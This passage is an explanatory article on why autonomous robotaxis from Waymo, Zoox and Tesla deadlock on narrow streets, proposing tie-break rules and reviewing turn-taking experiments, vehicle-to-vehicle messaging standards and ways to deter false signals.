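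After the contact, the cars were probably following a safety procedure. According to InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!*, a Waymo that detects an abnormal force comes to a controlled stop while remote specialists review its sensor data. The specialists can suggest a way out but can't steer the car, so Waymo may have to send someone. The cars had the same owner, but that didn't prevent the contact or clear the street quickly.

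Zhou also describes a video from November 2024 that more closely resembles the Austin encounter. Two Waymos were waiting behind a delivery van when a third tried to pass the van from the opposite direction and stopped, with a fourth behind it. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that each vehicle acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion when several meet in a tight space.

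A fleet can also get stuck without any disagreement. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymos lined up behind a van in San Francisco, apparently because none would cross a double solid line. Waymo had said a year earlier that its cars had started crossing such lines to get past a delivery truck. Whatever made the first car wait probably made the other 22 wait too, whereas at least one of 23 human drivers would almost certainly have gone round.

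### Why identical drivers get stuck

Suppose two cars running the same program meet head-on, midway between two passing places. Each has the same information about the other, so a program without randomness makes the same choice for both. If the program keeps going, the cars end up nose to nose. If it gives way, both cars reverse, find the road clear and drive forward again. Simulated cars trained against copies of themselves also got stuck head-on.

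Random choices can break the symmetry. Suppose that every 5 seconds each car decides at random whether to reverse or go. An attempt succeeds if exactly one car reverses.

| Chance that each car reverses | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average time to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 28 s |
| 50% | 50% | 10 s |
| 90% | 18% | 28 s |
| 100% | 0% | Never |

Two very polite cars take as long as two very stubborn ones.

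The three cars in Austin ran different software. If World Journal's account is right, the Zoox gave way and the Waymo went ahead, but this didn't clear the street because the Zoox had no room to move aside. A rule for which car yields on a narrow street should therefore depend on the available space, not on which car drives more cautiously.

### A tie-break for the Austin street

One such rule is that the car closer to a passing place moves into it while the other waits. If the distances are about equal, a random draw decides which car moves. The table applies this rule to the Austin street as World Journal describes it, but the distances and the free space behind the Cybercab are invented.

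| Car | Nearest place where it can let others pass | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercab | Already at the kerb | Stays there |
| Waymo | Free kerb behind the Cybercab, 10 m back | Reverses |
| Zoox | None, because a parked vehicle blocks it after 6 m | Waits, then drives through |

The Waymo reverses for 10 seconds at 1 metre per second, waits perhaps 8 more for the Zoox and then sets off again, losing a little over 20 seconds in total. A random draw alone would have chosen the Zoox to give way half the time, but the Zoox couldn't have done so.

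The rule has two weaknesses. The Waymo's sensors may not detect the vehicle parked behind the Zoox, so the Waymo can't always tell which car should reverse. A time limit would help. If the car that should reverse hasn't moved after 5 seconds, the other one tries. The rule also rewards a car that rushes past the last passing place, since it is then further from one than the car it meets. To prevent this, the rule could require whichever car entered the narrow stretch second to back out.

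When two vehicles can't pass each other on a slope, California's Vehicle Code requires the driver going downhill to yield and, if necessary, back up to a place where they can. Any car can follow this rule without communicating with the other, but the law has no such rule for flat streets.

### How people learn to take turns

People who meet repeatedly can do better than a random draw by taking turns. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied how this happens in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. They recruited 300 people online and paired them. Each person steered a small robot car over the internet, watching through its camera, on a single-lane road with their partner's car coming the other way. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%.

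Each pair played ten rounds. Players earned up to $1.50 per round, with smaller payments for longer drives and nothing after 30 seconds. Some cars automatically braked before an obstacle, some automatically swerved off the road at the last moment, some did both and some did neither. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

Suppose a driver earns 10 points for an unobstructed drive and loses 4 for swerving by hand. If two drivers both go straight, they crash and get nothing. If they take turns swerving, they average 8 points each, compared with 6 if both always swerve. Now suppose automatic steering prevents the crash when both go straight, and each driver loses only 3 points. Going straight then earns 7 points if the other driver also goes straight and 10 if the other swerves, while swerving earns 6 either way. Both drivers therefore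 go straight every time and get 7 each, although they could still average 8 by taking turns.

The results largely followed this logic. The table gives the share of rounds that formed part of a turn-taking sequence.

| Automatic assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

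Turn-taking began when one driver moved aside slowly and from a distance, which gave the partner time to notice and go straight. The partner might then give way in the next round, and was more likely to if the two had exchanged messages. Automatic braking slowed the cars and made drivers more likely to give way. Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 48.6% of rounds with automatic braking, compared with 34.6% with manual driving.

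With automatic steering, players drove faster and let the machine swerve for them. They sent a message 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% in manual driving, and often passed each other before the message could arrive. In the last row of the table, players would have earned the most by taking turns, but they rarely did.

Despite the lack of courtesy, people with automatic steering earned more than any other group, including the pairs who had learned to take turns. When messages were available, they averaged $0.654 per round, compared with $0.558 for manual drivers. This worked because both cars had grass to swerve onto, whereas parked cars filled that space on the Austin street.

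Shirado and colleagues also switched automatic steering off halfway through the game for 15 pairs, and found no significant increase in giving way. They conclude that the effect on people's habits persists. But with only 15 pairs driving five more rounds each, the experiment could have missed a moderate recovery. A follow-up with 120 pairs, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. It again found that automatic steering shifted people towards self-interest, and that this shift outweighed the more considerate driving that realism encouraged.

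The participants met the same partner ten times, which strangers in traffic rarely do. Robotaxi fleets do meet repeatedly, and their operators can keep records. A company could let a Zoox car through today and check whether Zoox's cars give way to its own next week.

### What the cars could tell one another

The engineering body SAE International divides cooperation between vehicles into four classes in its standard J3216. The examples show how each might have helped in Austin.

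| Class | What a car sends or receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | Where it is and what it has detected | The Zoox reports a parked vehicle 6 metres behind it |
| Intent-sharing | What it plans to do | The Waymo announces that it will drive forward |
| Agreement-seeking | A proposal that others can accept or refuse | The Zoox asks the Waymo to reverse 10 metres, and the Waymo accepts |
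| Prescriptive | An instruction it must follow | A road authority orders the Waymo to reverse |

If the cars had shared their status, that would have solved the problem of the hidden obstacle. Sharing intentions may not end a standoff, because two identical cars may both signal that they will yield, then both signal that they will go. They still need a tie-break or an agreement on which goes first.

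European researchers and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, have worked on manoeuvre coordination messages for this purpose. In a design that Lehmann, Günther and Wolf published in 2018, every car regularly broadcasts the path it plans to follow. If a car would prefer a path that conflicts with another car's plan, it broadcasts the preferred path too, as a request. It takes that path only after the other car accepts by changing its plan to leave room. Otherwise, it keeps to its original plan. In Austin, the Zoox would have requested a path straight ahead, and the Waymo would have replied with a plan to reverse.

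In *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (Cui et al., 2025), language models drove simulated cars, sent one another messages in plain language and discussed afterwards how to cooperate better. Models that had practised this way coordinated better than models that had not. Human drivers could understand such messages, and the messages can describe situations that no standard anticipated. But they can also be ambiguous, and composing them takes time. Shirado's participants managed with two fixed phrases, so cars on a narrow street may not need to converse.

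### Why rival fleets have no common protocol

The radio messages cars exchange in everyday use are mostly simple. Some Volkswagen models in Europe, for instance, have broadcast their position and warned other cars of hazards since around 2020. According to 凤凰网, Austin is the only city in the world where all three robotaxi companies operate, and their cars cannot communicate or coordinate with one another.

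The first obstacle is that a car's radio is useless until other cars have one too. If a tenth of cars have radios, both cars will have one in only about one in a hundred chance encounters. A mandate could solve this problem. US regulators proposed one for new cars in 2017 but withdrew the proposal in 2023. The Federal Communications Commission had meanwhile given more than half of the radio band reserved for such messages to other uses, such as Wi-Fi.

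Companies may also gain by staying out of such an agreement. With the payoffs used earlier for the game of chicken (4 for going while the other yields, 1 for yielding), a fair draw gives each car an average of 2.5. A fleet whose rivals usually yield does better than that without the draw, but only until the rivals stop yielding too and both get nothing. Sharing plans could also reveal how a company's planner works, and if a car reversed into a cyclist at another company's request, it could be unclear which company was liable.

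Rivalry between the companies makes coordination harder. Infobae's *En video* (2026) reports that Tesla published clips of its robotaxis braking for cars from Waymo and Avride, another robotaxi company, to promote its safety record. Neither rival answered a journalist's questions about the clips. But the cars could break a tie using things they can both detect, such as a slope or a gap in the parked cars, without radio contact or revealing their plans. The companies would only have to agree on the rule.

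### Making false messages expensive

A car that can signal that it has no room to reverse can also send that signal when it does have room. Digital signatures are the usual protection against outsiders. Each car signs its messages with a certificate from a trusted authority, which can revoke the certificate if someone misuses it. A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the message is true.

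Genuine requests can also cause trouble. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos* (2026) describes a prankster who had 50 Waymo cars ordered onto one street. Checking signatures might not stop someone who misuses real accounts. Orders that a car must obey need the strictest checks, because a forged police instruction could clear a street of cars or fill it with them.

Cars can check some claims against their own sensors. If the Zoox reports a parked vehicle behind it, the Waymo may see part of that vehicle, and other cars passing later could check the rest. Suppose a false claim saves a car 20 seconds and these checks expose one in ten false claims. Lying stops being worthwhile if the penalty exceeds 200 seconds, for instance if the company's cars have to give way in more than ten later encounters and lose 20 seconds each time. The penalty should apply only to a pattern of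 false claims, since an honest car can also misjudge the gap behind it.
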